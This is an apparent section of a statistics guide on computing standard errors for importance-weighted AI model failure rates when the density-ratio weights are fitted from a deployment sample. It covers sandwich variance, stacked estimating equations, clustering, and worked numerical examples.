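We pool the evaluation set and the deployment sample, with S = 1 for a deployment prompt and S = 0 for an evaluation prompt. From here on, φ(x) denotes the features of a prompt, because ψ is the standard letter for an estimating equation, and β denotes their coefficients. The first feature is always 1, so the first coefficient is the intercept. The classifier's odds that a prompt comes from deployment are exp(β'φ), where β'φ is the sum of each coefficient times its feature. The corresponding probability π is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

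Logistic regression finds the β for which the following expression, known as the score, sums to zero over all n + m prompts:

ψ1 = (S − π)φ.

For a feature that marks risky prompts, this means that the number of risky prompts that the classifier expects to come from deployment equals the number that do. The failure rate solves a second equation:

ψ2 = (1 − S) · exp(β'φ) · (Y − μ).

The factor 1 − S removes the deployment prompts, which have no grades. Setting the sum of ψ2 to zero and solving for μ gives the self-normalized estimate μ̂. The odds would have to be multiplied by n/m to give density ratios, but this factor cancels in μ̂ and in everything below.

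If β were known, the second equation alone would define an M-estimator. Stefanski and Boos call such an estimator a "partial M-estimator" and complete it by adding an equation for each unknown quantity, which they call stacking. *Stratification and weighting via the propensity score* (Lunceford and Davidian, 2004) uses the same construction in medicine, solving the logistic score equations for a patient's probability of treatment jointly with the equations for the weighted average outcomes.

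*On variance of the treatment effect in the treated* (Reifeis and Hudgens, 2020) is the closest match to an AI evaluation. It weights untreated patients by their odds of treatment rather than by inverse probabilities. If "treated" means "from deployment" and "untreated" means "from the evaluation set", the paper's weighted average for untreated patients is exactly μ̂.

### The influence of each prompt

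Let β and μ now stand for the true values. A first-order expansion of the classifier's equation around β gives

0 ≈ Σψ1 − I(β̂ − β), so β̂ − β ≈ I⁻¹ Σψ1,

where I = Σ π(1 − π)φφ', summed over both samples. Expanding the failure equation gives

0 ≈ Σψ2 + G(β̂ − β) − D(μ̂ − μ),

with two more sums, both over the evaluation set only:

- G = Σ exp(β'φ)(Y − μ)φ'
- D = Σ exp(β'φ)

Substituting the first result into the second leaves

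μ̂ − μ ≈ Σ (ψ2 + G·I⁻¹·ψ1) / D.

The error of the estimate is now approximately a sum with one term per prompt. Call the term for prompt i its influence, uᵢ. If the prompts are independent, the variances of the terms add, and the estimated variance is simply

V̂ = Σ uᵢ².

D is the total weight, which puts the result on the scale of a failure rate. I is the information matrix of the logistic regression, which measures how precisely the two samples determine the coefficients. A prompt adds most to I when π is near one half, and almost nothing when the classifier assigns the prompt to one sample with near certainty. The product I⁻¹ψ1 is how much one prompt shifts the coefficients.

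G converts that shift into a change in the failure rate. It has one entry per feature. The entry is large when prompts with that feature carry substantial weight and fail much more or less often than average. It is close to zero when the feature is unrelated to failure, so errors in that feature's coefficient barely affect μ̂. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) finds the corresponding term for conformal prediction, where the error of a fitted parametric ratio enters through the average of the ratio's derivative times the outcome's deviation from its mean.

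The fixed-weight formula drops the second term, G·I⁻¹·ψ1, which leaves Σψ2²/D², the variance derived in the first section. Since ψ2 is zero for every deployment prompt, those prompts add nothing to the sum, and m doesn't appear in the formula. For given weights and grades, the fixed-weight standard error is the same whether the weights were fitted with 50 deployment prompts or 50,000.

*Inference with weights* (2025) interprets the missing term by rewriting the estimating equations for propensity weights. It shows that these equations implicitly estimate the average features of the target population, up to a transformation. Uncertainty in the weights is therefore uncertainty about those averages, which in an AI evaluation is mostly uncertainty about the deployment mix.

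### The name, and a warning about software

In matrix form, the recipe uses A, the matrix of minus the derivatives of the summed equations, and B, the sum of the products ψψ':

| | Column for β | Column for μ |
|---|---|---|
| A, row for ψ1 | I | 0 |
| A, row for ψ2 | −G | D |
| B, row for ψ1 | Σψ1ψ1' | Σψ1ψ2 |
| B, row for ψ2 | Σψ2ψ1' | Σψ2² |

The variance matrix of all the estimates together is A⁻¹B(A⁻¹)'. It is called a sandwich because B is the "meat" between two copies of A⁻¹, the "bread" (Stefanski and Boos). *Transportability without positivity* (2023) uses the same formula to carry trial results over to another population, but calls B the "filling". Multiplying out the matrices gives Σuᵢ² again as the bottom right entry.

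For a correctly specified likelihood, A and B agree in large samples, and the sandwich reduces to the inverse information matrix that ordinary regression software uses. This reduction doesn't apply here because ψ2 doesn't come from a likelihood. The off-diagonal block of B does simplify, since only graded prompts have a nonzero ψ2. *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* (2021) uses the same simplification in its variance formula for a convenience sample weighted to resemble a national health survey, where the cross term is a sum over the convenience sample alone.

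An evaluator can compute μ̂ by regressing Y on a constant with the fitted weights and then request a "robust" standard error from the software. The word "robust" is misleading here because this sandwich includes only one equation, ψ2. The regression command takes the weights as a column of numbers, without the classifier that produced them, so the result is the fixed-weight standard error, apart from small-sample factors that some programs apply.

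Reifeis and Hudgens list R's *sandwich* and *geeglm* and SAS's *REG* procedure among the tools that produce this version. In their example with 1,000 simulated patients, *geeglm* gave a standard error of 0.044 and the stacked equations gave 0.058. They prove that the usual robust version can be too small or too large for odds weights. Orihara (2023), in *Evaluating the Conservativeness of Robust Sandwich Variance Estimator*, warns that it often makes intervals too narrow for this kind of estimate.

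### Computing it

The calculation needs the features, the labels S, the grades and an ordinary linear-algebra library.

1. Fit an unpenalized logistic regression of S on φ(x), with an intercept, to the pooled n + m prompts. Save each prompt's π.
2. For each evaluation prompt, compute the odds π/(1 − π). Their sum is D, and μ̂ is the sum of the odds over failures divided by D.
3. Compute I = Σ π(1 − π)φφ' over all prompts and G = Σ odds·(Y − μ̂)·φ' over the evaluation prompts.
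4. Solve the linear system Iγ = G' for γ, which has one entry per feature.
5. Compute each prompt's influence. For an evaluation prompt it is [odds·(Y − μ̂) − π·γ'φ]/D, and for a deployment prompt it is (1 − π)·γ'φ/D.
6. Add up the squared influences and take the square root to get the standard error. The 95% interval is μ̂ ± 1.96 times this.

Two checks catch most coding errors. The influences must sum to zero, because both estimating equations do, and setting γ to zero must reproduce the fixed-weight standard error exactly.

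Packages can also solve the two equations and compute the sandwich variance. *The Calculus of M-Estimation in R with geex* (2017) presents an R package that does this for any set of unbiased estimating equations the user writes. *Delicatessen* (2022) describes a Python library with the same purpose and a set of prebuilt equations. Reifeis and Hudgens also list SAS's *CAUSALTRT* procedure, which accounts for fitted weights.

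If the classifier gives deployment and evaluation prompts different training weights, for example to balance the classes, the same training weights must multiply ψ1 and the terms of I. Stefanski and Boos allow the equations to sum to a remainder instead of zero, as long as it grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. A ridge penalty of fixed strength on the coefficients meets this condition, and its effect vanishes in large samples. If the strength grows in proportion to the sample size, the penalty's bias remains even in large samples, and no variance formula accounts for it.

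### The two-cell example with 1,000 deployment prompts

Now suppose the evaluator in the two-cell example estimates the deployment mix from m = 1,000 ungraded prompts, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 are risky. The odds are 980/5,000 = 0.196 for each ordinary prompt and 20/5,000 = 0.004 for each risky one. Their sum over the graded prompts, D, is 1,000, and μ̂ is still 0.396%.

The algebra is simplest with one indicator feature per cell, which is equivalent to using an intercept plus a risky indicator. The matrix I is then diagonal, with entries of about 819 for ordinary prompts and 19.9 for risky ones. The entries of G are −1.92 and 1.92, so γ is −0.0023 for ordinary prompts and 0.0964 for risky ones. The next table shows both parts of the influence before division by D.

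| Prompts | Number | ψ2 | G·I⁻¹·ψ1 | Sum of squared totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, ordinary, failure | 10 | 0.1952 | 0.0004 | 0.3826 |
| Evaluation, ordinary, no failure | 4,990 | −0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Evaluation, risky, failure | 500 | 0.0040 | −0.0004 | 0.0065 |
| Evaluation, risky, no failure | 4,500 | −0.00002 | −0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| Deployment, ordinary | 980 | 0 | −0.0020 | 0.0038 |
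| Deployment, risky | 20 | 0 | 0.0960 | 0.1845 |

The last column adds up to 0.579. Dividing by D² = 1,000,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.076 percentage points, compared with 0.063 from the fixed-weight formula. The 95% interval widens from 0.27%–0.52% to 0.25%–0.55%. If the normal approximation holds, the fixed-weight interval would contain the true rate only about 89% of the time. The ten ordinary failures and the twenty risky deployment prompts account for 98% of the variance, although they are only 30 of the 11,000 prompts.

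A calculation without matrices confirms the result. In this example, a deployment prompt's influence is (f − μ)/m, where f is the failure rate of its cell, and an evaluation prompt's influence is w(Y − f)/n, where w is its density ratio. The deployment terms reflect noise in the deployment mix, and the evaluation terms reflect noise in the failure rates. The number of risky prompts in a random deployment sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 4.4, and replacing an ordinary prompt with a risky one raises μ̂ by (10% − 0.2%)/1,000, or 0.0098 percentage points. The mix therefore contributes a standard error of 0.043 points, and the failure rates within the two cells contribute 0.0625 points. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.076 points.

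The first part is usually easier to reduce because deployment prompts don't need grading. Using 10,000 deployment prompts instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error to 0.064 points.

The second term of the influence can both add and remove variance. Here it changed the evaluation prompts' influences from w(Y − μ)/n to w(Y − f)/n, which removed the variation between cells and slightly lowered the prompts' contribution to the variance. In other evaluations, that reduction can exceed what the deployment sample adds, making the sandwich interval the narrower of the two.

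### Fixed sample sizes

The derivation treats the n + m prompts as independent draws from one pool, so chance determines how many come from each source. In practice, evaluators choose n and m, but this doesn't change the result because the ratio m/n affects only the intercept, which cancels in μ̂.

The cancellation also appears in the formula, where the intercept's entry in G is the sum of odds·(Y − μ̂), which is zero by the definition of μ̂. The influences therefore average zero within each sample as well as over the pool (in large samples, when the classifier has free features beyond the cells). With n and m fixed, the variance is the sum of squared deviations from each sample's mean. Those means are zero, so the variance still equals Σuᵢ². In the table, the 980 ordinary deployment prompts contribute −1.92 in total and the 20 risky ones contribute +1.92. The zero averages within each sample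 depend on the classifier having an intercept.

*Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs* (2021) covers the same arrangement in medicine, with a trial and a separately drawn sample of its target population. It uses stacked equations so that the final variance includes the uncertainty from fitting the models. Its theory assumes that the fraction of people outside the trial who are sampled converges to a positive constant. It notes similar assumptions in the literature on choice-based sampling, where researchers decide in advance how many cases of each type to collect.

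### Weights from other fitting methods

When the weights come from a method other than a logistic classifier, the only change to the recipe is that ψ1 becomes the equation that method solves.

With separate density models there are two such equations. Let q(x; b) be the model for deployment and p(x; a) the model for the evaluation set, each fitted by maximum likelihood to its own sample, and let w = q/p. Write s_q and s_p for the derivatives of log q and log p with respect to their parameters. A small change in b changes w by w·s_q, and a small change in a changes it by −w·s_p. The influences are then

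- for a deployment prompt, G_q·I_q⁻¹·s_q / D
- for an evaluation prompt, [w(Y − μ̂) − G_p·I_p⁻¹·s_p] / D

Here D is the sum of w over the evaluation set, and G_q and G_p are the sums of w(Y − μ̂)s_q' and w(Y − μ̂)s_p' over the same prompts. I_q and I_p are the information matrices of the two models, each summed over its model's training sample. The minus sign appears because the weight has the evaluation density in its denominator.

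In the two-cell example, each density model is a share of risky prompts, and these formulas again give 0.076 points. An evaluator who knows the deployment distribution exactly can omit the first line. If a model was trained on a third dataset, its errors come from that dataset, and the examples in it need their own influences. Inverting I_q or I_p is infeasible for neural density models with millions of parameters, so these models need the methods for flexible classifiers discussed later.

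*Inference with weights* applies the stacked approach to entropy balancing as well as to logistic regression. Entropy balancing picks weights of the form exp(β'φ) that make the weighted feature averages in one sample match those in the other. KLIEP solves the same problem when it uses weights of this form. The classifier score becomes

ψ1 = Sφ − (1 − S) · exp(β'φ) · φ,

and I becomes the sum of exp(β'φ)φφ' over the evaluation set. G and D keep their definitions. The vector γ is now the set of coefficients from a weighted linear regression of Y − μ̂ on the features, which makes the influences easy to interpret. A deployment prompt contributes its predicted deviation γ'φ/D, and an evaluation prompt contributes its weighted residual, exp(β'φ)·(Y − μ̂ − γ'φ)/D.

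### Clustered prompts and repeated outputs

Adding up squared influences is only correct for independent prompts. Deployment samples often contain many prompts from the same user, and builders of evaluation sets often write dozens of prompts from one template. The remedy is to add up the influences within each cluster first and then square the totals:

V̂ = Σ over clusters of (Σ uᵢ within the cluster)².

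Stefanski and Boos note that the matrices keep their form for clustered data, but the sums are over independent clusters instead of observations. A template or user that appears in both samples counts as one cluster, and its total includes its prompts from both.

Clustering can increase the standard error substantially. Suppose the 20 risky deployment prompts in the example come from four users who sent five each, while every other prompt is independent. The contribution of these 20 prompts to the sum of squares rises fivefold, from 0.184 to 0.922, and the standard error increases from 0.076 to 0.115 points. If instead the ten ordinary failures came from two templates, with five failures each, the standard error would be 0.145 points. Both estimates depend on so few clusters that the normal approximation is questionable, but they are much closer to the true standard error than 0.076.

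Some deployment samples follow a sampling design, such as one that samples a small product more heavily than a large one. *Practical considerations for sandwich variance estimation in two-stage regression settings* (2022) handles these by multiplying each unit's terms in the stacked equations by its sampling weight, the inverse of its chance of selection. Survey software then takes the influences as input and accounts for the strata and clusters.

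Evaluators often sample several outputs for each prompt. In that case, Y should be the share of the prompt's outputs that fail, and each prompt should remain a single row in every formula. The influence then includes both the randomness of the outputs and the differences between prompts. Entering every output as an independent row is a mistake, because sampling more outputs per prompt reduces only the variation due to the randomness of the outputs.

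If the example had ten outputs per prompt, and the model always failed on the prompts where it failed before and never on the others, the additional outputs would contain no new information. The correct standard error would still be 0.076 points, but treating the 100,000 outputs as independent would give 0.048. Averaging within each prompt also keeps prompts with more outputs from counting more than their weights allow.

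### Conditions for the formula

The first condition is that the parametric model for the weights is correct, which Lunceford and Davidian assume. For logistic regression, this means that the log of the density ratio is a linear function of the chosen features. Adil and Błasiok point out that this holds if the two distributions belong to the same exponential family. For example, the model needs only x as a feature for two normal distributions with equal spread, but also needs x² if the spreads differ.

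The sandwich standard error is robust only in the sense that, when the model is wrong, it still measures the sampling variation of μ̂ around the value μ̂ approaches in large samples. Stefanski and Boos explain this property for M-estimators in general.

The theory also assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the samples grow. This is a reasonable approximation with a dozen topic labels and 10,000 prompts, but not with a thousand embedding dimensions and 1,000 deployment prompts. Using the data to choose the features can also make the variance invalid. *Constructing g-computation estimators* (2025), on estimating equations in epidemiology, states that any variable selection not based on domain knowledge must be included in the stacked equations for the variance to be valid. Evaluators who try several feature sets and keep the one with the best fit rarely include this step, and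 most selection rules can't be written as a smooth equation.

A second condition is that the weighted variance E_p[w²(Y − μ)²] is finite. For a 0-or-1 outcome with a failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, this means the squared weights have a finite average. Pournaderi proves that with known weights this condition is necessary and sufficient for a normal limit at the usual rate, where halving the error takes four times as much data. The size of the largest possible weight doesn't matter.

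If the average of the squared weights is infinite, the estimate converges more slowly and its limiting distribution isn't normal. For weights whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like 1/t^1.5, Pournaderi's result implies that halving the error takes about eight times as many graded prompts, provided the very largest weights are unrelated to the outcome. The problem can't be detected from the variance that software reports, because that variance is finite for any finite sample.

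Finally, both samples need enough prompts in every region that matters. *Causal inference in absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020) distinguishes structural gaps in overlap, which remain however much data is collected, from random gaps, which occur by chance in a given sample. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (Campbell and Remiro-Azócar, 2025) makes the same distinction for clinical trials with external controls and adds that random gaps are a particular danger in small samples.

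A random gap can make the sandwich interval too short just when the estimate is worst. In the two-cell example, a sample of 100 deployment prompts contains two risky ones on average, and the standard error should be about 0.15 percentage points. But the sample has a 13% chance of containing no risky prompts. The fitted weight of every risky evaluation prompt is then zero, and the estimated failure rate is 0.2%. Because all 100 deployment prompts are of the same kind, the formula includes no uncertainty about the mix and gives a standard error of 0.063 points. The interval, 0.08% to 0.32%, excludes the true rate of 0.396%.

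## When fixed-weight intervals are too narrow and when they are too wide

An interval that treats fitted weights as known can be too wide or too narrow, because fitting has two opposite effects on the variance of the estimate. It removes chance imbalance from the evaluation set, which lowers the variance, and it brings in the sampling error of the deployment mix, which raises it. A well-known result in causal inference is therefore that estimated weights give a less variable estimate than the true weights, while survey statisticians and some recent Bayesian work find that estimating the weights adds variance. Which effect is larger depends mainly on the size of the deployment sample.

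### How fitting removes variance

Suppose the evaluator in the two-cell example knows both mixes exactly, but the randomly drawn evaluation set happens to contain 5,100 ordinary prompts and 4,900 risky ones. The failure rates within the cells are 0.2% and 10%, as before. With the true weights, 1.96 and 0.04, ordinary prompts get slightly more than 98% of the total weight, and the self-normalized estimate is 0.388%. If the evaluator instead divides the known deployment shares by the observed evaluation shares, the weights are 0.98/0.51 and 0.02/0.49. Ordinary prompts then get exactly 98% of the weight, and the estimate is 0.396%, the correct value. The fitted weights differ from the true density ratio in a way that corrects for the imbalance in this sample.

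Herren and Hahn (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores*, give this explanation for why fitted propensity scores can produce less variable estimates than true ones, a puzzle they trace to Rosenbaum (1987) and Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003). A propensity score is a patient's probability of receiving a treatment, and dividing by it makes treated and untreated patients comparable. In simulated data with two binary patient traits and 100 patients per data set, the estimated treatment effect had a standard deviation of 0.70 with the true scores and 0.24 with fitted ones. Part of that reduction comes from using an unnormalized estimator, which is especially sensitive to imbalance. *Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler* by Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007) reports a similar large-sample reduction for numerical integration.

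The cancellation works only if the weights are fitted on the same data they are applied to. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, studied off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one decision rule to estimate how well another would do. They found that weights fitted on the same data often gave a lower error than either the true weights or weights fitted on a separate data set.

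Herren and Hahn's simulations show that fitting the scores on a larger sample can increase error. They generated 5,000 patients with randomly assigned treatment and revealed the outcomes of only 50. Fitting a logistic regression for the scores on those 50 gave a root mean squared error of 0.39, while fitting it on all 5,000 gave 0.65. The larger fit was closer to the true scores but did not correct the imbalance among the 50. An evaluator who grades a random part of a large benchmark and fits the classifier on all of it would have the same problem. To correct it, Herren and Hahn fit a second logistic regression on the graded part, with the first model's log-odds as the only predictor.

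Zhou, Hanna and colleagues show algebraically in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) that weights fitted by counting turn a weighted average into a doubly robust estimator, which also uses predicted outcomes. In the two-cell example, the prediction for a prompt is its cell's observed failure rate. They also find that fitting the weights on a longer history lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones.

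An AI evaluator who estimates the deployment mix from m logged prompts has a source of error that is absent from these results, none of which involves a separate, finite sample from the target. In off-policy evaluation, the analyst chose the target decision rule and knows it exactly. In Herren and Hahn's problem, the patients were drawn from the target population itself, so the noise in its mix is present whether the scores are true or fitted.

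### How an estimated target mix adds variance

Survey statisticians have long studied this error, because they often adjust a survey so that its age and sex groups match totals from another, usually larger, survey. Dever and Valliant (2010), in *A comparison of variance estimators for poststratification to estimated control totals*, note that many researchers then use a variance formula meant for exact population totals, and conclude that it can seriously underestimate the variance.

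In the dissertation *Sampling Weight Calibration with Estimated Control Totals*, Dever (2008) measured how much the usual variance is too low when the cell totals come from another survey. The test population was 21,664 people from a US health survey, divided into 16 age-and-sex cells, and each of the 4,000 simulated surveys missed some people in every cell. When the benchmark survey, which supplied the cell totals, was smaller than the survey under analysis, the usual variance was as much as 50% too low for the estimated number of uninsured people and 35% too low for the estimated number who had delayed medical care. Under normal theory, a variance that is 50% too low makes a nominal 95% interval cover only about 83% of the time. Even with the largest benchmark survey, roughly 20 times the size of the smaller analyzed survey, the usual variance was at least 4% too low.

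These percentages are for totals, so they include errors in the overall head count as well as in the mix. A failure rate depends only on the mix, so the underestimate could be smaller there.

### Both terms for cell-based weights

With cells, one short derivation gives both effects. Let p_c and q_c be the shares of cell c in the evaluation population and in deployment, f_c its failure rate, and w_c = q_c/p_c its true weight. Hats mark the values observed in the samples. The fitted weight is q̂_c/p̂_c, so the estimate is

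μ̂ = Σ p̂_c · (q̂_c/p̂_c) · f̂_c = Σ q̂_c f̂_c.

The observed evaluation share p̂_c has cancelled, and with it the chance imbalance. To first order, the remaining error is

μ̂ − μ ≈ Σ q_c(f̂_c − f_c) + Σ (q̂_c − q_c)f_c.

The first sum depends on the grades and the second on the deployment sample, and these errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add. A cell has about n·p_c graded prompts, which gives f̂_c a variance of f_c(1 − f_c)/(n·p_c). The second sum is the error in averaging f_c over m random deployment prompts. The variance is therefore

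true variance ≈ (1/n) Σ (q_c²/p_c) f_c(1 − f_c) + (1/m) Σ q_c(f_c − μ)².

The fixed-weight formula averages w²(Y − μ)² over the evaluation population. Within a cell, (Y − μ)² has mean f_c(1 − f_c) + (f_c − μ)², so

fixed-weight variance ≈ (1/n) Σ (q_c²/p_c) f_c(1 − f_c) + (1/n) Σ (q_c²/p_c)(f_c − μ)².

Both variances contain the same grading term. The fixed-weight formula omits the noise in the deployment mix, (1/m) Σ q_c(f_c − μ)², and includes an imbalance term that fitting has already removed. Subtracting gives

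true − fixed-weight ≈ Σ q_c(f_c − μ)² · (1/m − w_c/n).

The last factor is positive when m·q_c is less than n·p_c, which means the cell has fewer prompts in the deployment sample than in the evaluation set. If this is true of every cell, the fixed-weight interval is too narrow for any kind of failure whose rate differs between cells. If every cell has more deployment prompts than evaluation prompts, the interval is too wide for those failures. If some cells have more and others fewer, whether the interval is too narrow or too wide depends on which cells have failure rates far from the average. If all cells have the same failure rate, the two variances are equal whatever the sample sizes.

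### The two-cell condition

Call the ordinary cell A and the risky cell B. The two deviations from μ are then f_A − μ = −q_B(f_B − f_A) and f_B − μ = q_A(f_B − f_A). Putting them into the last formula gives

true − fixed-weight ≈ (f_B − f_A)² · q_A q_B · [1/m − q_A q_B/(n p_A p_B)].

So with two cells, the fixed-weight interval is too narrow exactly when

m·q_A·q_B < n·p_A·p_B.

The failure rates affect the size of the error but not its direction. Each side of the condition measures how precisely one sample estimates its own mix. The estimated log-odds of the deployment mix have variance 1/(m·q_A·q_B), and the same formula applies to the evaluation set with its own size and proportions. The interval is too narrow when the log-odds estimate is less precise for the deployment mix than for the evaluation mix.

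In the running example, n·p_A·p_B is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500, and q_A·q_B is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The interval is too narrow until the deployment sample size m reaches 2,500/0.0196, or about 128,000 prompts, which is nearly 13 times the size of the evaluation set. The threshold is this high because only one deployment prompt in fifty is risky.

The fixed-weight standard error is 0.0626 percentage points in every row of the next table. The coverage figures come from the normal approximation.

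| Deployment prompts (m) | True standard error (points) | Coverage of the nominal 95% fixed-weight interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.151 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.0761 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.0640 | 94% |
| 128,000 | 0.0626 | 95% |
| Mix known exactly | 0.0625 | 95% |

Above 128,000 prompts the interval is too wide, but only by 0.2% at most. The imbalance term makes up less than half a percent of the fixed-weight variance here, because most of the noise comes from the ten ordinary failures, and fitting the weights can't remove that noise. Using the causal-inference result would therefore barely narrow this evaluator's interval, while ignoring the deployment sample could make it much too narrow.

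For given mixes and failure rates, coverage depends on m and n only through their ratio. If the evaluator grades 100,000 prompts instead of 10,000 but keeps m at 1,000, coverage drops from 89% to 58%, because the fixed-weight interval shrinks to less than a third of its former width while the true standard error falls only from 0.076 to 0.048 points.

### Cases where the interval is far too wide

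The imbalance term matters more when the cells predict failure well. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model never fails on ordinary prompts and always fails on risky ones, and that the evaluator knows that exactly 2% of deployment prompts are risky. Then f_c(1 − f_c) is zero in both cells, and the known mix adds no error. As long as the evaluation set contains both kinds of prompt, the estimate is exactly 2% in every repetition, so its true variance is zero. The fixed-weight formula still gives a standard error of 0.039 points and an interval of 1.92% to 2.08%.

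If the evaluator instead estimates the mix from 1,000 deployment prompts, the same graded outputs give nearly the same fixed-weight interval, but the true standard error is 0.44 points, so the interval is about 11 times too narrow. The estimate is the share of risky prompts in the deployment sample, and the interval contains 2% only if exactly 20 of the 1,000 prompts are risky, which happens about 9% of the time.

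A less artificial case is an evaluation set made up almost entirely of hard prompts. Let 98% of the 10,000 evaluation prompts be risky and 2% ordinary, the reverse of deployment, with failure rates of 10% and zero. The deployment failure rate is 0.2%. Each of the 200 ordinary prompts has a weight of 49, and although none of them fails, they account for about 82% of the fixed-weight variance. This is entirely noise from chance variation in the number of ordinary prompts, which fitted weights correct. With a known deployment mix, the true standard error is 0.006 points and the fixed-weight one is 0.015, about two and a half times too large. (In a real evaluation, 200 prompts without a failure would not prove a failure rate of zero, a problem for the later section on small counts.)

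The interval in this case has the right width at m = 10,000 deployment prompts, according to the two-cell condition. With 1,000 prompts, it is about a third as wide as it should be. A small deployment sample can add more variance than fitting the weights removes, even when fitting removes most of the fixed-weight variance.

### Evidence from treatment effects

In the simulations behind their warning about odds weights, Reifeis and Hudgens found that fixed-weight intervals could be too narrow or too wide. In four scenarios with 1,000 patients each, the nominal 95% fixed-weight intervals covered the true value 87%, 100%, 93% and 100% of the time. Intervals from stacked equations covered it 94% or 95% of the time. The correct standard error ranged from 0.56 to 1.31 times the fixed-weight one.

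Two of the scenarios have a single binary patient trait, so the two-cell condition applies directly, with treated patients as the deployment sample and untreated patients as the evaluation set. In the first scenario, about 158 patients are treated and 842 are not. The two sides of the condition are about 20 and 207, so the interval should be too narrow, and its coverage was 87%. In the second, about 737 patients are treated and 263 are not. The two sides are 156 and 54, and the interval was too wide, with 100% coverage.

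These figures don't carry over directly to a failure rate, because they are for the difference between treated and untreated outcomes and so include noise from the treated group. The cell formulas reproduce the variances that Reifeis and Hudgens report for both scenarios, and also give the variance of the weighted average outcome for untreated patients alone, which corresponds to a weighted failure rate. In the first scenario, the correct standard error for that average is 1.84 times the fixed-weight one, and coverage would be about 71%, compared with 87% for the treatment effect. In the second scenario, the ratio is 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the treatment effect, so the fixed-weight interval is still too wide, but by less. The ratio is lower for the treatment effect because most of the noise in the target mix cancels between the two groups, and an AI evaluation has no second group of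 outcomes to cancel it.

Reifeis and Hudgens also analyzed how smoking affected the activity of 18,510 genes in a group of Finnish men. They used the same men and weights for every gene, but the fixed-weight standard errors were too large for most genes and too small for hundreds of others, compared with the stacked equations. With several features, the direction of the error depends on the outcome. An evaluator who grades the same outputs for several kinds of failure, using the same weights, may therefore need an interval wider than the fixed-weight one for one kind and narrower for another.

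### Weights from an independent sample

Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, prove a general result for weights fitted on separate data. Let n be the number of weighted observations and m the size of the independent sample that determines the weights, and suppose that n/m approaches a constant c as both grow. If the model for the density ratio is correct, the variance of the estimate, multiplied by n, approaches

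I⁻¹(J + K_c)I⁻¹, with K_c = c·A·Σ_γ·A′.

I and J give the usual fixed-weight sandwich, without K_c. Σ_γ is the variance of the fitted weight parameters, scaled by m. A measures how strongly a change in these parameters moves the estimate, as G did in the previous section.

K_c can't be negative, so weights from an independent sample never reduce the variance. This agrees with the cell formulas. If the evaluator knows the evaluation mix from how the set was built and estimates only the deployment mix, the weights are q̂_c/p_c. These weights don't correct the chance imbalance, and K_c is (n/m) Σ q_c(f_c − μ)². In the running example with m = 1,000, this increases the variance by 48%. If the evaluator also estimates p_c, but from a different sample, the error in p̂_c adds another term.

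When m is much larger than n, K_c disappears and the fixed-weight formula is correct. When m and n are of similar size, the evaluator has to include K_c. When m is much smaller than n, the theorem no longer applies, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the error in the weights may be the largest source of uncertainty.

Thomas and colleagues also ran simulations with fitted weights. In the simplest simulation, the source distribution was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target was normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Each of 100 runs used 200 source points and 50 target points. They fitted the weights using a logistic regression with polynomial terms up to the fourth power, then estimated the target's mean and standard deviation with a weighted Bayesian model. The next table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true value, before and after a sandwich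 correction that treats the weights as fixed.

| Quantity | Weights | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | True | 89% | 91% |
| Mean | Classifier | 62% | 70% |
| Standard deviation | True | 95% | 92% |
| Standard deviation | Classifier | 53% | 48% |

With 100 runs, a coverage of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between true and classifier weights. The fixed-weight correction closes less than a third of the coverage shortfall for the mean. For the standard deviation, it makes coverage worse. Thomas and colleagues attribute this result mainly to bias, since widening an interval around a biased estimate may not help. But widening an interval can't reduce its coverage, so the correction must have narrowed the interval in at least five runs.

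The simulation is an imperfect test of the theorem for two reasons. Its intervals are Bayesian credible intervals, which aren't guaranteed to have any particular coverage over repeated samples, and Thomas and colleagues say that weighted credible intervals generally need calibration to achieve it. The simulation also fits the weights by five-fold cross-fitting on the same source points that it later weights, rather than on an independent sample, and the paper notes that the theorem doesn't cover this. Cross-fitting keeps each point out of the fit that determines its own weight, but it doesn't generally remove the variance that comes from fitting the weights.

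Bias accounts for part of the poor coverage, but the estimates also varied far more than they did with true weights. For the mean, the average error with classifier weights was −0.10, but the root mean squared error was 1.107, compared with 0.072 for true weights. An error this large alongside 62% coverage suggests that a few runs went badly wrong, probably because the fourth-power terms gave enormous weights to a few points in the tails. No large-sample formula would describe such runs well. Using only the 50 target points, unweighted, gave an error of 0.129 and 91% coverage. An AI evaluator could do the same only for failures common enough to appear among 50 deployment prompts.

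A second simulation, a regression with four coefficients and a noise parameter, used 500 source points and 200 target points. After the correction, coverage ranged from 46% to 78% with classifier weights and from 71% to 87% with true weights. Coverage fell short of 90% even with true weights, so fitting the weights can't explain the whole shortfall.

### Choosing the size of the deployment sample

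The cell formula also shows how many deployment prompts an evaluator needs. To keep the noise in the mix below a share s of the fixed-weight variance V̂, the sample must satisfy

m ≥ Σ q_c(f_c − μ)² / (s·V̂).

In the running example, the numerator is 0.000188 and V̂ is 3.92 × 10⁻⁷, so with s = 10% the evaluator needs about 4,800 prompts. The fixed-weight interval would then cover about 94%, although the sample is far smaller than the 128,000 at which the two variances agree. The sandwich variance gives correct coverage in large samples without this many prompts, but a small m still makes the estimate less precise.

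Before grading, the numerator is unknown, but it can't exceed μ times the highest failure rate in any cell. For rare failures, V̂ is roughly μ times the average weight of deployment failures, divided by n. Combining the two gives a cautious rule:

m ≥ n × (highest cell failure rate) / (s × average weight of deployment failures).

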